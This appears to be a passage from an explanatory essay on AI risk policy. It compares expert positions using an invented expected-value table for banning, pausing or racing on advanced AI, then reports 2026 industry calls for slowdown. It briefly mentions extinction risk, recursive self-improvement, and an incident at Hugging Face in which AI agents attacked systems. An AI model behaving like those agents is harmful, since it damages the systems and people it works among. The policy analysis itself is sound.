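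The journalist Derek Thompson also doubts that resilience is enough. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, agrees with them that AI will affect jobs slowly, but thinks that abilities that surprise even developers justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies can release. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such restrictions would delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most, so governments should concentrate on building defences. They admit that the US government has done little of this, which weakens their case for relying on defences.

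### Three options and a hidden hazard

An invented example helps show why these people disagree. Suppose a government has to decide whether companies may build a much more capable kind of AI. This AI may have a severe hazard that nobody has detected. The government can prohibit it, let companies build it in steps and stop if they find the hazard, or let them build it at full speed. The table gives the value of each result.

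| Choice | No severe hidden hazard | Severe hidden hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Do not build | 0 | 0 |
| Build in steps | 70 | −200 |
| Build at full speed | 100 | −1,000 |

Building in steps gives up 30 points of benefit because it takes longer, but it limits the damage if the hazard exists. If p is the chance of the hazard, the expected values are:

Steps = 70 × (1 − p) − 200 × p = 70 − 270p

Full speed = 100 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p = 100 − 1,100p

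If the chance is 2%, full speed is worth 78 and steps are worth 64.6. At 10%, full speed is worth −10 and steps are worth 43. At 30%, both are negative, so not building is better. Full speed is best below 3.6%, steps are best between 3.6% and 25.9%, and not building is best above that.

A government that distrusts all such probabilities could compare only the worst outcome of each option. It would choose not to build, because the worst outcome of not building is 0, compared with −200 or −1,000 for the other options. But it would make the same choice even if the chance of the hazard were one in a trillion, and this rule would have prevented many useful technologies.

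Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the whole calculation, because they think nobody can reliably estimate the costs and benefits either. The numbers in the table are not good enough to guide a real government. But the calculation helps show which assumptions matter, and anyone who prefers one of the three options is relying on some of them.

### Whether a warning comes in time

The table assumes that companies building in steps will always find the hazard early enough to limit the damage. If warnings always come too late, building in steps also leads to −1,000 when the hazard exists. It then never does better than full speed, because it gives up some of the benefit without preventing any of the damage. Full speed is best if the chance of the hazard is below 9.1%, and not building is best above that.

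Real warnings might come in time in some cases but not others. The next table shows how this affects the case for building in steps.

| Chance that a warning comes in time | Steps are best if the chance of the hazard is |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3.6% to 25.9% |
| 75% | 4.8% to 14.9% |
| 50% | 7.0% to 10.4% |
| Below 37.5% | Never |

Whether warnings come in time can matter more than the chance of the hazard itself. Bensinger and colleagues quote two statements by Hinton about the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, one giving 10% over the next 20 years and the other more than 50%. If these were estimates of the hazard in the table, and warnings always came in time, the lower figure would favour steps and the higher one not building. If warnings always came too late, both would favour not building.

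Yudkowsky and Soares expect no usable warning of the failure that matters most. Campos and colleagues rely on repeated testing to provide that warning, and Narayanan and Kapoor rely on organisations to discover faults while AI is still doing less important work.

### Whether people can recover, and what stopping costs

If people could repair most of the damage, building at full speed might also lose only 200. It would then always be at least as good as building in steps, and it would be better than not building as long as the chance of the hazard was no more than 33%. Howell's plan to compensate victims suits harms of this kind.

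Extinction would be far worse than −1,000. Suppose the loss from a missed warning is 1,000,000, and companies building in steps miss only 1 warning in 1,000. Not building would then be the best choice if the chance of the hazard were above 5.5%, compared with 25.9% if companies never missed a warning.

Resilience could reduce the losses from the hazard. If better defences halved the losses in the original table to −100 and −500, steps would be the best option when the chance of the hazard is between 7.0% and 41.2%, so a government could reasonably accept a greater chance of it. This works for cyberattacks and perhaps for pandemics, but not if the AI can also defeat the defences.

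The value of 0 for not building also assumes that enforcing the prohibition causes no losses and that everyone obeys it. If inspections, unused chips and conflicts between countries reduced that value by 50 points, building in steps would be better than not building as long as the chance of the hazard was below 44%. If a rival country builds the AI at full speed anyway, a country that has stopped could still suffer the loss of 1,000.

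This second problem is a reason to seek a treaty, and it also divides people who want AI development to stop. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes a campaign focused on persuading developers to stop unilaterally (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*). Mowshowitz thinks people who are building something that might kill everyone should stop and tell others to do the same. Stopping alone makes more sense if it persuades others to stop than if competitors continue the work.

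### The calls to slow down in 2026

During 2026, many people inside AI companies came to favour something like building in steps. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the American government for tools to slow AI if necessary. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace so that risk prevention could keep up. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed.

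Each company still has a reason to keep going while its competitors slow down. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes a game-theory analysis by researchers at MIT and Columbia University suggesting that rivals could slow down together if they had enough trust and transparency. A company that can check on its competitors has less reason to fear that they are secretly racing ahead.

Amodei has since proposed legislation, but Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that AI safety experts think it would still allow dangerous progress. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders are instead promoting a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until federal safeguards are in place. In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026)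 criticised Anthropic for pursuing AI that can build itself. If AI systems can rapidly improve their successors, a slower start may not leave people enough time to respond to a warning.

### Measures that all of them could support

The three positions overlap more on gathering information about AI than on its development. Campos and colleagues want companies to report incidents to regulators or industry bodies. Narayanan and Kapoor also support mandatory reporting of harmful events, and MIRI's draft treaty would give whistleblowers secure ways to report violations. Campos and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor, and Amodei all support independent audits.

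Better reporting would help show whose assumptions are right. It could reveal whether dangerous behaviour usually appears while people can still correct it, and it could also provide earlier warnings. In the invented example, raising the chance of a timely warning from 50% to 75% roughly triples the range of probabilities over which building in steps is the best choice.

MIRI also partly agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how to use extra time. It expects a prohibition to give countries time to make critical infrastructure more resilient. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders a useful head start, and that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run.

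They would still disagree about how to respond to a reported incident. After another incident like the one at Hugging Face, Yudkowsky and Soares would probably see it as one more reason to stop development. Campos and colleagues' framework would require the company to revise its risk estimates and pause if its safeguards were no longer sufficient. Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into strengthening the systems that the agents had attacked.
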